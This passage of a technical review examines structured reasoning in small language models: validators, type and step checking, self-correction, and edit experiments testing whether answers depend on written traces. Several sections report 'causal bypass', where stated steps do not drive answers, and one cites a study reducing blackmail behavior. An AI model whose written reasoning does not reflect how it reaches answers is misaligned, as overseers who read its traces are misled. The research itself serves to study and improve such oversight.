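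Asking a judge repeatedly has a similar weakness. Suppose that a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers three times out of four and always rejects the rest. Its overall false acceptance rate is again 0.3, but taking the majority of three verdicts raises it to about 0.34, because the convincing wrong answers usually get a majority. The acceptance rate for correct answers also rises, from 0.95 to 0.99, but by a smaller factor, so the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 68% to 66%. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling exactly when they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judging models met this condition on one set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

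### Why validation can't establish faithfulness

The same calculation applies if "faithful" replaces "correct". In the rubric example, a model that adds up its marks and a model that settles on 7 first can write identical text. A validator that reads only the text would then accept both at the same rate.

In symbols, let φ be the share of traces with a given wording that are faithful, and v the rate at which the validator accepts that wording. Among the accepted ones, the faithful share is

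φv / (φv + (1 − φ)v) = φ.

Neither validating steps nor retrying changes the share, whether the validator is a schema check, a theorem prover or a judging model.

Passing a check could still correlate with faithfulness across traces with different wording. For instance, a model that computes its grade from its marks will rarely write a sum that doesn't add up. But someone would have to measure that correlation by editing traces and checking whether the answers change. Several papers on step checking call a trace "faithful" when its steps are valid, which is different from the answer causally depending on those steps.

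### Checking types and units

Perrier's system is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming, in which a proposition corresponds to a type and a proof to a program of that type, so a proof assistant can check a proof by checking types. Perrier applies this idea to school arithmetic. The model writes a JSON program that lists the numbers in the problem, the operations on them and the answer, and labels each number with a unit such as dollars or a count.

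Software turns the program into a graph and checks that a path leads from the given numbers to the answer. It also measures how many operations have suitable inputs and how many treat units consistently, which rules out adding dollars to a count, for example. A relaxed gate requires the path and suitable inputs for at least 30% of the operations. A strict gate raises that threshold to 80%, applies it to units as well, and requires the numbers to be consistent. The model writes three programs per question, and the system takes a vote among those that pass.

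Perrier tested this with GPT-5, a large model, on 199 GSM8K word problems. The relaxed gate scored 69.8% and the strict gate 54.3%, while a baseline that asked GPT-5 for only the answer scored 19.6%. The 50-point gain is weak evidence for type checking because the baseline is implausibly low. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 49% on GSM8K with a masked JSON format in the tests described earlier. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often cut short during development, which might have affected the baseline, though Perrier doesn't make that connection. Even the programs that the relaxed gate rejected were right 41% of the time, twice the baseline's rate.

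The difference between accepted and rejected programs is better evidence. The paper's counts give s and f directly:

| Gate | Right programs accepted (s) | Wrong programs accepted (f) | Right among all programs | Right among accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 67% | 17% | 64% | 87% |
| Strict | 62% | 10% | 64% | 92% |

So the checks separate right programs from wrong ones, although easy questions may account for part of the gap. The counts cover 1,200 programs, which doesn't match the 597 expected from three programs for each of 199 questions. It is also hard to see how a vote over all programs without the gate scored only 36% if 64% of individual programs were right.

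With the relaxed gate, 140 questions had at least one accepted program, and the system got 139 questions right. Nearly all of its failures were questions it declined to answer because the gate had accepted no program. That is a lot of abstention for school arithmetic, but it may suit a setting where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the model correctly finds a total of $940. But it labels the 60 as a count, so the strict gate rejects the program for subtracting a count from dollars. Perrier presents this as a success for unit checking, but it seems closer to a false rejection, since the reasoning is fine and only the label is wrong. The units are also too coarse to catch some real mistakes. The system labels both clusters of raspberries and single raspberries as counts, so a program that added 6 clusters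 to 20 berries would satisfy the unit rule.

Forcing the form with a strict grammar did worse than the softer version (48.9% against 69.8%) and left far fewer questions with an accepted program. The paper's abstract calls a well-typed trace a certificate of "computational faithfulness", but Perrier later concedes that the traces need not causally drive the model.

### Checking one claim at a time

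*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim before the model makes the next one. The main tests use grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, which of three people owns which pet. The model makes one claim per turn, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program called a constraint propagator tracks the values still possible for each person. When it accepts the claim, it removes the cat from everyone else's options. If this leaves someone with only one option, it fills that in too. If a claim leaves someone with no options, the program rejects it and explains the contradiction.

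A second version adds a hint after each accepted claim, which names an undecided cell with the fewest remaining options. With Claude Haiku, a model of undisclosed size, the results were:

| Method | 14 puzzles written for the study | 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prose | 0 | 0 |
| Checked claims | 12 | 28 |
| Checked claims with hints | 14 | 34 |

The comparison with prose is doubtful. Some of the ZebraLogicBench puzzles have only two houses and three attributes, which leaves eight possible answers, and a capable model should solve at least a few of these puzzles. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their parser misread the baseline answers of Claude Sonnet, a larger model that also scored zero. A similar fault may have affected Haiku's prose answers, but not the scores for checked claims, which come straight from the grid.

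A smaller experiment on six puzzles tested the two parts of the method separately. With hints but no error reports, the model solved every puzzle in three runs. With error reports but no hints, it solved 72%, and it failed because it kept repeating steps without making progress. It rarely contradicted an earlier claim, so the validator had little to reject. The software's bookkeeping appears to account for most of the method's success, as the solver and search did in SEM-CTRL. By the paper's estimate, the propagator filled in about 60% of the assignments automatically. The hints are supposed to list candidates without giving the answer, but two of the hints in the printed example list only one candidate.

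The propagator checks whether a claim is consistent with earlier accepted claims, but not whether the clues imply it. At the start, every value is possible for everyone, so the propagator accepts any first claim about who owns what. If a clue puts Bob in the blue house and the model's first claim puts him in the red one, the system replies that the deduction is correct and checks later claims against that mistake. Usmanova and colleagues state this limit clearly.

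The method also suits only some problems. On 35 algebra questions, checked claims without hints scored 66%, compared with 89% for ordinary prose reasoning. The test sets are tiny, and the study includes no model known to be small.

### Translating prose into something checkable

Grid puzzles and school arithmetic are easy to write in a checkable form. A system has to translate ordinary prose reasoning into that form first, usually with another language model. A translation error can make the checker reject a good step or, if the translator fixes a mistake in the original, accept a bad one.

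Zhong and colleagues try to prevent the second kind of error by translating in two stages. One model call reads only the question and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. A second call translates the reasoning into steps, each of which calculates something, states an assumption, draws a deduction or gives the conclusion. A translator that saw the reasoning from the start might leave out a constraint that the reasoning had broken. But the separation is incomplete, because the published prompt for the second call includes an instruction to add any further assumptions that the reasoning uses. A false assumption can therefore end up on the list that later checks treat as given.

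VeryTrace then runs four checks:

- Each step must have the right fields and refer only to earlier results.
- The constraints must hold throughout the trace. For a robot route, one constraint might be that the robot never enters a blocked square.
- Each step must be valid. Software recalculates the sums, and a judging model assesses the deductions.
- The conclusion must follow from the steps, which a judging model also assesses.

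On worked solutions to school problems, the validator accepted 9.7% of wrong traces and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. With s = 0.886, f = 0.097 and p = 0.4, the formula gives about 86% correct among accepted traces. This is a strong result, but the mathematics was easy and the validator needed an 80-billion-parameter model to translate and judge.

The share of checking that software can do varies widely by subject. Software checked 81% of the calculations in competition mathematics but about 3% on questions about family relationships, so a judging model did almost all the validation for those questions. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the software checks with model judgements, accuracy fell from 90% to 83% on the mathematics and from 82% to 77% on the longest robot routes, but only from 69.4% to 67.9% on the family questions.

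The best test of the whole system uses the same 80-billion-parameter model to reason, translate and judge. Its success rate on the robot routes rose from 60% to 89%. On the mathematics, it solved 27 of 30 problems, up from 25, which could easily be chance. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 1 problem to 8, but a stronger model checked its work, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing step checking on small models. The system translates each step into Prolog, a logic programming language, then checks that the premises don't contradict one another and that they imply the new claim. For the second check, a solver looks for a case where the premises are true but the claim is false. If a trace goes from x² = 9 to x = 3, for example, the solver can set x to −3, so the step fails and the system can show the model the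 counterexample.

To catch translation errors, the system makes two separate translations and compares them. If a small rewording that fits the original text removes a failure, the system classifies the failure as a translation error. Before this audit, 46.6% of cases failed, including 20.1 percentage points from translation errors and 5.5 from programs that wouldn't run, so the checking process itself caused more than half of the apparent failures. After several rounds of correction, the pass rate rose from 53.4% to 81.4%. This shows how unreliable a single translation can be, but it doesn't prove that the newly accepted traces were sound, because an auditor that can reword a step can also remove a real mistake from it.

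SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, on 240 human-checked traces. It beat the judging models and reward models it was compared with, but its score is still far too low to guarantee that a trace is correct. The traces came from Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and a 20-billion-parameter model. The two smallest often made arithmetic errors and left out premises, both of which a program can look for. Cui and colleagues report that the feedback improved answers over repeated rounds, especially for smaller models. However, a 120-billion-parameter model did the translating and wrote the feedback, so a developer who can run only a small model can't expect the same results.

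### Self-critique under a schema

Having the small model criticize its own work takes fewer resources. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a schema makes such critiques more useful. Qwen3-8B answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model wrote a reflection and tried again, up to five times. In one condition, it wrote the reflection in free prose. In the other, constrained decoding required the model to choose one of five error types and then write a correction rule. The types were looking in the wrong place, missing the link between two facts, inventing facts, drawing a bad inference and getting the format wrong.

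Accuracy on 100 questions fell from 50% with free reflections to 38% with the schema. With the schema, the model failed 23 questions it had solved with free reflections and solved 11 it had failed. If the schema had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.059). The model identified formatting as the problem in 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, and in 58 runs it repeated the same formatting diagnosis on every attempt. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and attributes it to the demands of a strict format, which leave the model too little capacity to find deeper errors.

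The result is a useful warning, but the design doesn't support that explanation. Zhou picked 55 of the questions because the free version had solved them on its second to fifth attempt, and the other 45 because it had failed them. Some of those 55 successes involved luck, so even a second run of the free version would probably fail a few of them. The reported baseline is 50%, although the selection implies 55%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is reasonably fair if the 50% comes from a fresh run, but it favors free reflections if that figure comes from rescoring the original run.

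Many of the formatting diagnoses may also have been right. Zhou describes using Qwen3-8B to judge whether answers matched in meaning, so the model was grading its own answers. But the paper also describes the scoring as rigid string matching, which fits the printed examples. When the correct answer was "three centuries", the system rejected "Three". The free reflection correctly noted that only the phrasing was wrong, yet the model repeated "Three". The schema version diagnosed a formatting error, told the model to write "Three centuries", and succeeded. Zhou acknowledges many such scoring failures among the questions left after the first attempt, and considers them the main reason for the formatting diagnoses.

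In another example, the model was asked which of two bands, Lawson or American Music Club, has more members. It gave the correct answer, Lawson, on its second attempt, but the software extracted "..." and marked it wrong. The next reflection included the false claim that American Music Club probably had more members. The model answered Lawson again, and this time the software read it correctly. Zhou presents this as a case where formatting complaints hid a deeper error until the third attempt, but the transcript suggests that the model succeeded by ignoring the critique that supposedly fixed the problem.

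The schema could still have done harm simply because it puts the error type before the correction rule and has no field for examining the failed attempt first. Similar schemas, which put the answer before the reasoning, lowered accuracy in earlier tests. Adding such a field, fixing the scoring and rerunning both conditions on newly chosen questions would help separate these causes. Zhou suggests dropping the schema whenever a diagnosis repeats without success, which would at least end the loops.

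### Other tests of self-correction in small models

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, show how easily formatting can distort this kind of experiment. They asked Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 12B, to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. They then split the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = change in readable answers + answers that became readable − answers that became unreadable,

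where the last two terms count only right answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at first and 68 after revision. If nine of the new right answers replace outputs that the software couldn't read, and one right answer has turned wrong, the revision made the model's readable answers slightly worse. The apparent gain of eight points comes entirely from formatting.

This happened often. In the 12 combinations of model and task where many answers were unreadable, formatting had a larger effect than changes to the answers themselves. Self-correction seemed to do harm when the prompts led to truncated revisions, but seemed to help once Chen and colleagues fixed those prompts. They also used constrained decoding to extract readable answers from reasoning the models had already written, which closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change in readable answers.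 Zhou's experiment needs the same breakdown, because it counts a revision that only repairs the format as a successful correction.

After separating out the effect of formatting, Chen and colleagues found that the effect of revision depended on model size. Models with 4 billion parameters or more rarely changed their answers, so revision made little difference on most tasks. By contrast, the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models had 16 to 21 times the odds of changing an answer or making a correct one wrong. The comparison covers only four Qwen checkpoints, all compressed to 4 bits and run with thinking mode off.

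*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) is more optimistic about weaker models. It separates noticing an error, locating it and correcting it, and reports that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests this is because strong models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. Zhou uses this idea to explain the formatting diagnoses, but the comparison involved GPT-3.5, Claude and DeepSeek, so it is weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model. A high correction rate also isn't enough if the model changes many right answers to wrong ones.

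If a model repairs a wrong answer with probability r and damages a right one with probability d, then one round of revision changes accuracy a by (1 − a)r − ad. Repeated rounds with the same rates move accuracy towards r/(r + d). A model that starts at 70% with r = d = 0.1 falls to 66% after one round and approaches 50% with further rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports such a decline in Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell and then leveled off when the prompt kept asking "Are you sure?"

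Tasks with explicit constraints may be an exception. Chen and colleagues cite *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) for the finding that self-correction fails on open reasoning but helps on some tasks where the model can check its answer against stated conditions. A developer can often write a program to do that check instead, though.

A system could also ask for a revision only when the model seems unsure of its answer. Chen and colleagues found just one combination of model and task where this looked worthwhile, and the gain on new questions was negligible. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence did not reliably indicate which answers were wrong. The larger models had better-calibrated confidence but rarely improved an answer by revising it.

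## Whether the answer depends on the structured steps

Interventions can test whether an answer depends on the steps, which validation can't establish. Somov and colleagues edited four kinds of structure in responses from twelve models. The models' answers often agreed with the structures they had originally produced, but many of those answers didn't change as they should have when the structure changed.

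### Editing the structure

The experiment divides each response into the question X, the structure M and the answer Y. To separate the route through M from the shortcut straight from X to Y, Somov and colleagues keep X fixed, replace M with an edited version M\*, and have the model write Y again. As in the rubric example, a rule C gives the right answer for every structure in their four tasks:

| Task | Structure the model writes | Edit | Questions |
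|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | True-or-false marks on 6 to 8 items | Flip marks | 1,233 |
| Checking claims (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 sub-questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| Checking statements against a table (TabFact) | A query that a program could run on the table | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | The value of each variable, line by line | Change one value | 788 |

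The paper justifies this setup with the front-door criterion, a condition for estimating causal effects without an experiment. The criterion assumes that X affects Y only through M, which is in doubt here. The test doesn't need the criterion, though, because the experimenters set M themselves.

If the model's structure was wrong, they replace it with the correct one from the dataset (a "correction"). If it was right, they introduce an error that changes the implied answer (a "counterfactual edit"). In both cases, the software places the edited structure in the model's half-written reply, followed by a label such as "Final grade", so the model only has to fill in the answer.

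In one example, Qwen3-8B graded a student's explanation of ionization energies on eight items. The published prompt counts each true item as one point. The model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the experimenters changed one of the seven to false, the model correctly gave a grade of 6.

Two scores summarize the results. The first is the share of responses in which the answer matches the model's own structure:

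F_before = (1/N) · Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ].

The second also requires the new answer to match the edited structure:

F_both = (1/N) · Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ\*) = yᵢ\*].

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of responses. F_before measures self-consistency. The gap between the scores is the share of responses that were consistent before the edit but not after it.

The paper's example of a correction shows why F_both includes both conditions, although the paper seems to contain a miscount. Qwen3-8B marked four of eight items true and gave a grade of 6. The paper describes the marks as supporting a 6, but under its own rule they support a 4. After the correction left two items true, the model answered 2. It followed the corrected marks, but its original grade hadn't matched its original marks, so this response should fail F_both.

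### Results for small and large models

Each cell below gives F_before and then F_both, as percentages:

| Model | Rubric marks | Fact-check answers | Table queries | Code traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44 → 17 | 77 → 60 | 11 → 8 | 26 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 → 22 | 72 → 41 | 4 → 2 | 30 → 18 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 43 → 25 | 85 → 75 | 19 → 9 | 42 → 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 → 5 | 13 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 23 → 14 |
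| Qwen3-4B | 92 → 68 | 84 → 65 | 29 → 21 | 48 → 16 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 76 → 55 | 87 → 76 | 22 → 15 | 46 → 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 → 52 | 72 → 31 | 28 → 19 | 55 → 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 27 | 51 → 26 | 20 → 17 | 32 → 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82 → 67 | 86 → 46 | 47 → 34 | 54 → 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 → 75 | 85 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 66 → 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 → 64 | 81 → 59 | 47 → 35 | 60 → 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83 → 70 | 45 → 10 | 66 → 56 | 74 → 16 |

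Qwen3-4B is the best of the small models at grading. Its grade matched its marks 92% of the time, but only 68% of its responses also passed the edit. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-1.7B were 44% and 17%.

A small gap can mean that few of a model's responses were consistent before the edit, rather than that the model is faithful. Llama 3.2 3B has no gap on table queries because it scored zero both times. On rubrics, Llama 3.1 8B looks more faithful than Qwen3-4B because its gap is 8 points rather than 24, but similar shares of their initially consistent responses stayed consistent after the edit, 77% for Llama and 74% for Qwen. Llama's grade followed the marks both before and after the edit in only 27% of cases.

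Some of the lowest scores probably reflect formatting problems. A fact-check has two possible verdicts, so a model choosing at random would match its own checklist about half the time, but Llama 3.2 3B did so only 13% of the time. On table queries, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 28% when it answered without writing a query. Most likely, the software couldn't read many of its outputs.

Guessing can also inflate a score. After the edit, Gemma 2 2B's answers matched the table query 31% of the time, up from 4%. This increase doesn't show that the model relied on the edited query, because the answer is only true or false and random guesses would match about 50% of the time.

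### When a larger model relies on its structure more

Scale helps with rubrics but not with code traces. With rubrics, the four largest models passed both checks 64–75% of the time, and Qwen3-4B was the only small model to reach that range. With code traces, Qwen3-235B matched its own trace 74% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but only 16% of its responses passed the edit check, about the same as for Qwen3-4B.

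Somov and colleagues attribute this to what the model can do without the structure. A student's essay doesn't state how many rubric items it satisfies, so the model has to count them, and larger models count better. A code question, however, contains the whole program. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, and the input is 3. The trace correctly gives the intermediate value y as 4, and the experimenters change it to 7. The edited trace implies an answer of 14, but a model that can run the program without the trace will answer 8.

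Accuracy without any structure broadly supports this account. The models averaged 82% on fact-checks and 27% on grades when they answered directly. Requiring them to write the checklist lowered their fact-check accuracy to 59%, and the checklist still didn't reliably control their verdicts.

But a model that can answer directly may still use its structure. Falcon 3 7B got 93% of the fact-checks right without a checklist, and 76% of its responses still passed both checks. Llama 3.1 70B kept 43 of its 60 points on code traces, far more than any large Qwen model. Differences in training presumably matter, though nobody has identified which ones.

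Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. This is a problem for human oversight, where people edit a structure to fix it. The rate for corrections is also slightly inflated, because a correction doesn't always change the implied answer (two wrong marks can cancel out), and a model can then pass by keeping its original answer. However, corrections apply only to questions where the model's own structure was wrong. These questions are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

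### Evidence of bypass inside the network

Researchers call the shortcut around the trace causal bypass, and some have looked for it in the network's internal activity.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same question with and without a chain of thought. They then took the internal activity from the run without a trace and copied it into the trace's positions in the other run. If the answer depends on the trace, this should make the answer less likely. To allow for general damage, they repeated the swap at random positions outside the trace and calculated

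influence = max(0, D_trace − D_other) / (D_trace + D_other),

where each D is the fall in the answer's log-probability. A score of 0 means complete bypass. Both factual questions scored 0, three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13, and three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56.

The pattern fits the other evidence, but the study used only eight questions. Even with its trace intact, the model assigned every reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, so the scores measure changes in the likelihood of text it would almost never generate. It's better to treat the study as a demonstration of the method.

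In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a model's margin, meaning how strongly it favored the right answer over the closest rival. They then corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and measured again. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B's margin fell by 84% on average. Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the puzzles right, but its margin grew by about half when the reasoning was corrupted. Gemma's written steps seem to have reduced its margin for an answer it could already reach.

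Llama's loss is harder to interpret because one step was corrupted and the later steps were also missing. The same problem affects the near-total losses that Ye and colleagues report on school mathematics. The missing steps can't explain Gemma's result, since deleting steps that a model needs shouldn't make it more confident.

The difference between self-consistency and faithfulness also appears inside the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They broke each model's activity into separate features and compared the ones active when it answered directly with the ones active after it had reasoned. The overlap was generally high. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. High overlap barely predicted a large fall, since 54% of the high-overlap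 cases had an above-median effect and chance would give 50%. Internal agreement between the reasoning and the answer is therefore weak evidence that one drives the other.

### Dependence grows with difficulty

If models bypass a trace when they can manage without it, they should rely on it more when the task is hard for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on free-text reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted the rest, and let the model continue from there. The table shows how often it ended up with a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets:

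| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% (87%) | 22% (75%) | 41% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% (55%) | 63% (41%) | 66% (40%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5% (39%) | 3% (52%) | 17% (20%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. Llama is weaker than Gemma on all three tasks and followed errors more often on each. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in long reasoning, mostly recovered from errors on every task.

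The school mathematics errors were changes to numbers and symbols, while most of the other errors were misleading statements, so Jia and Mu checked whether the type of error was responsible for the difference. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 4% of the time in school problems and 65% of the time in harder multi-step arithmetic. Across nearly 29,000 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained. This percentage excludes whatever variation the statistical model did not explain.

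The rate for the hard puzzles is probably too high. Two people reread a random sample and attributed 24% of those outcomes to the inserted error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the tasks stayed the same, with 15% for general knowledge and none for school mathematics.

On a harder problem, a model needs its earlier steps more, but it is also worse at detecting errors in them. This design can't separate the two effects. A model that follows an error may be relying on its trace in a useful sense, or it may just be unable to do better.

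Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found a similar contrast by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. In models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, a deletion changed the answer 55% of the time on school mathematics, but 8% of the time when the model judged whether a film review was positive. A small model can judge most reviews without written reasoning, but it will still list reasons if prompted to.

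Xin's box puzzles, described earlier, also fit this pattern. These studies suggest that whether the answer depends on the steps varies with both the task and the model, so a developer should test the actual model on the actual task. They also suggest a trade-off, since a small model's steps may have little effect on its answers where it is reliable, and it makes more mistakes where the steps do matter.

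### Handing the calculation to a tool

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to close the gap. In the most effective one, the model doesn't write the final answer. It fills in the structure, for example a list of true and false values, and then calls a tool with that structure as input. The tool applies the rule C, and its output counts as the answer.

The gap shrank to less than 3 points in most of the combinations tested. The exceptions were mainly the smallest models. On rubrics, the gap remained at 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B, because these models couldn't reliably copy their own marks into the tool call. Software could do that copying instead, roughly as it does with executable graphs.

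The paper concludes that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation, since it disappeared once the model no longer had to calculate. For code traces, it concludes instead that strong models had been bypassing the trace. The tool test can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that adds badly and a model that doesn't use its marks will both look faithful once a program does the adding.

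The tool also doesn't improve the structure. With it, average accuracy across all twelve models fell from 49% to 28% on table queries, from 40% to 30% on code, and from 59% to 50% on fact-checks, while grading stayed about the same (28% and 29%). Falcon 3 7B dropped from 56% to 20% on table queries. When these models wrote their own answers, they were often right despite a bad structure, and the tool prevented this. Someone who only wants correct answers is probably better off without the tool, but a teacher who intends to check every mark might use it.

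### Stronger instructions

The standard prompt doesn't mention that someone may edit the structure, so it gives the model no particular reason to follow the marks when they conflict with the student's essay. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts. One mentioned possible edits and gave the structure priority. The other was more forceful and described the structure as the ultimate truth.

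The forceful prompt raised some scores and lowered others. Qwen3-8B's F_both rose from 52% to 63% on rubrics but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checks. Llama 3.1 8B did the reverse, falling from 27% to 17% on rubrics and rising from 26% to 35% on fact-checks. Several larger models improved a lot on fact-checks, including Qwen3-32B (from 50% to 76%) and Llama 3.1 70B (from 59% to 75%), so the paper's description of the gains as limited fits the small models better than the large ones. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on fact-checks fell from 40% to zero. Because there are only two verdicts, bad judgement alone is unlikely to make every answer wrong, so the cause is probably unreadable output.

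Basu and Chakraborty tried something similar on DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. They asked it to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. On 100 film reviews, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Training on edited structures

The third remedy was preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Each pair began with an edited structure. The preferred response followed the edit, and the other kept the original answer.

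| Model and task | F_before → F_both, standard | F_before → F_both, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, rubrics | 63 → 52 | 86 → 73 |
| Qwen3-8B, fact-checks | 72 → 31 | 93 → 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, table queries | 28 → 19 | 33 → 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, code traces | 55 → 30 | 60 → 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rubrics | 35 → 27 | 31 → 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fact-checks | 51 → 26 | 50 → 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, table queries | 20 → 17 | 22 → 18 |
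| Llama 3.1 8B, code traces | 32 → 22 | 41 → 34 |

Most of Qwen3-8B's rise from 52% to 73% on rubrics, which the paper highlights, came from better agreement before any edit. Of the responses that were consistent before the edit, the share that stayed consistent after it was 83% before training and 85% after training. Training made the model better at adding up its own marks but barely changed how often it followed edited ones.

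Fact-checks show the problem more clearly. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 72% to 93%, while F_both stayed around 30%. Training would seem to have worked very well if judged only by the finished outputs. Llama's gain on code traces looks more like real progress, but it is smaller than the variation in its score between training runs, which was about 14 points.

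### What changes when a mask enforces the structure

None of this involved constrained decoding. Somov and colleagues asked for the structure in the prompt and extracted it with simple text patterns. Most work on masking, including that of Nguyen and colleagues, measures accuracy and the share of outputs that parse but doesn't edit the steps.

A mask can't directly change how much the model relies on a given structure. If two runs contain the same prompt and the same structure, token for token, the model assigns each possible answer the same probability in both, whether or not a mask was active earlier.

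The mask can still matter indirectly, by changing which structures the model writes. It would remove the unreadable outputs that seem to have lowered some of the scores above. It might also make a small model write structures it would rarely write otherwise, and the model's answer might then depend less on them. Testing this would require running the model on the same questions and prompt with and without a mask, then making the same edits to both sets of structures. No published experiment appears to have done this.

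The closest study is *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* by Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026). Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and asks whether a causal claim follows. The model first writes a graph under a mask, with arrows where the data determine the direction of causation and plain lines where they don't. It then uses the graph to judge the claim in a second turn.

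The mask raised the share of questions for which Qwen3.5-27B produced a usable graph from 74.5% to 97.2%, and the F1 score for its final answers from 77 to 86. But about 80% of the usable graphs were valid with or without the mask.

For 192 questions, Sun and colleagues then replaced the graph with a different valid one that implied the opposite answer. When the input contained only the graph and the claim, the model's answer flipped 90% of the time. Reordering the entries in the graph flipped only 1% of answers, so the model was responding to the content. When the input also included the original data, the swap flipped only 28%.

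This is strong evidence that the question competes with the structure, but it doesn't show what effect the mask has. A solver built the graphs used in the swap, and Sun and colleagues didn't compare them with graphs written without a mask. The model is also three times the size of the largest small models. The whole method raised the 9-billion-parameter version's F1 by 20 points, but they didn't run the swap on that version.

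The result suggests that hiding the question from the model when it writes the answer is a practical option. On 128 questions, the 27-billion-parameter model was 89% accurate when it answered from its own graph alone and 93% accurate when it could also see the data. That four-point loss is modest given that the model can no longer bypass the graph, at least on a task where the graph contains everything the answer needs.

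### What an edit can miss

An answer can stay the same because the edit looked out of place, rather than because the model bypassed its structured steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares handwritten edits with resampling, in which the model rewrites a sentence until it produces one with a different meaning. The handwritten edits mostly had effects near zero, and the models often ignored them or quickly wrote over them. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating a behavior such as blackmail from the model's responses. These results suggest that Somov and colleagues may have underestimated how much the models use their structures, because a flipped mark, though it reads naturally enough, is one the model had good reason not to write.

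Repeated information can also hide an answer's dependence on a step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model can often recover the right answer after an important step is edited, because other steps contain the same information. Rubrics largely avoid this problem because each mark appears only once, but code traces repeat variables on later lines, so changing one value can leave the old one visible elsewhere.

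The model may also have noticed the error and corrected it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models trained for long reasoning. Most of the models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. In Somov and colleagues' format, the model can't write a correction like this because it has to answer immediately after the edited structure. In the code example, answering 8 counts as a failure even though the program returns 8.

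Letting the model continue in prose doesn't fully solve this. When the model reaches the right answer despite an error in a step, someone still has to decide whether it corrected the error or never used the step. Jia and Mu asked a judging model to sort these recoveries into the two groups. The share classed as silent bypass, where the model never used the step, ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. The share of wrong answers stayed the same, so it is the more reliable measure.

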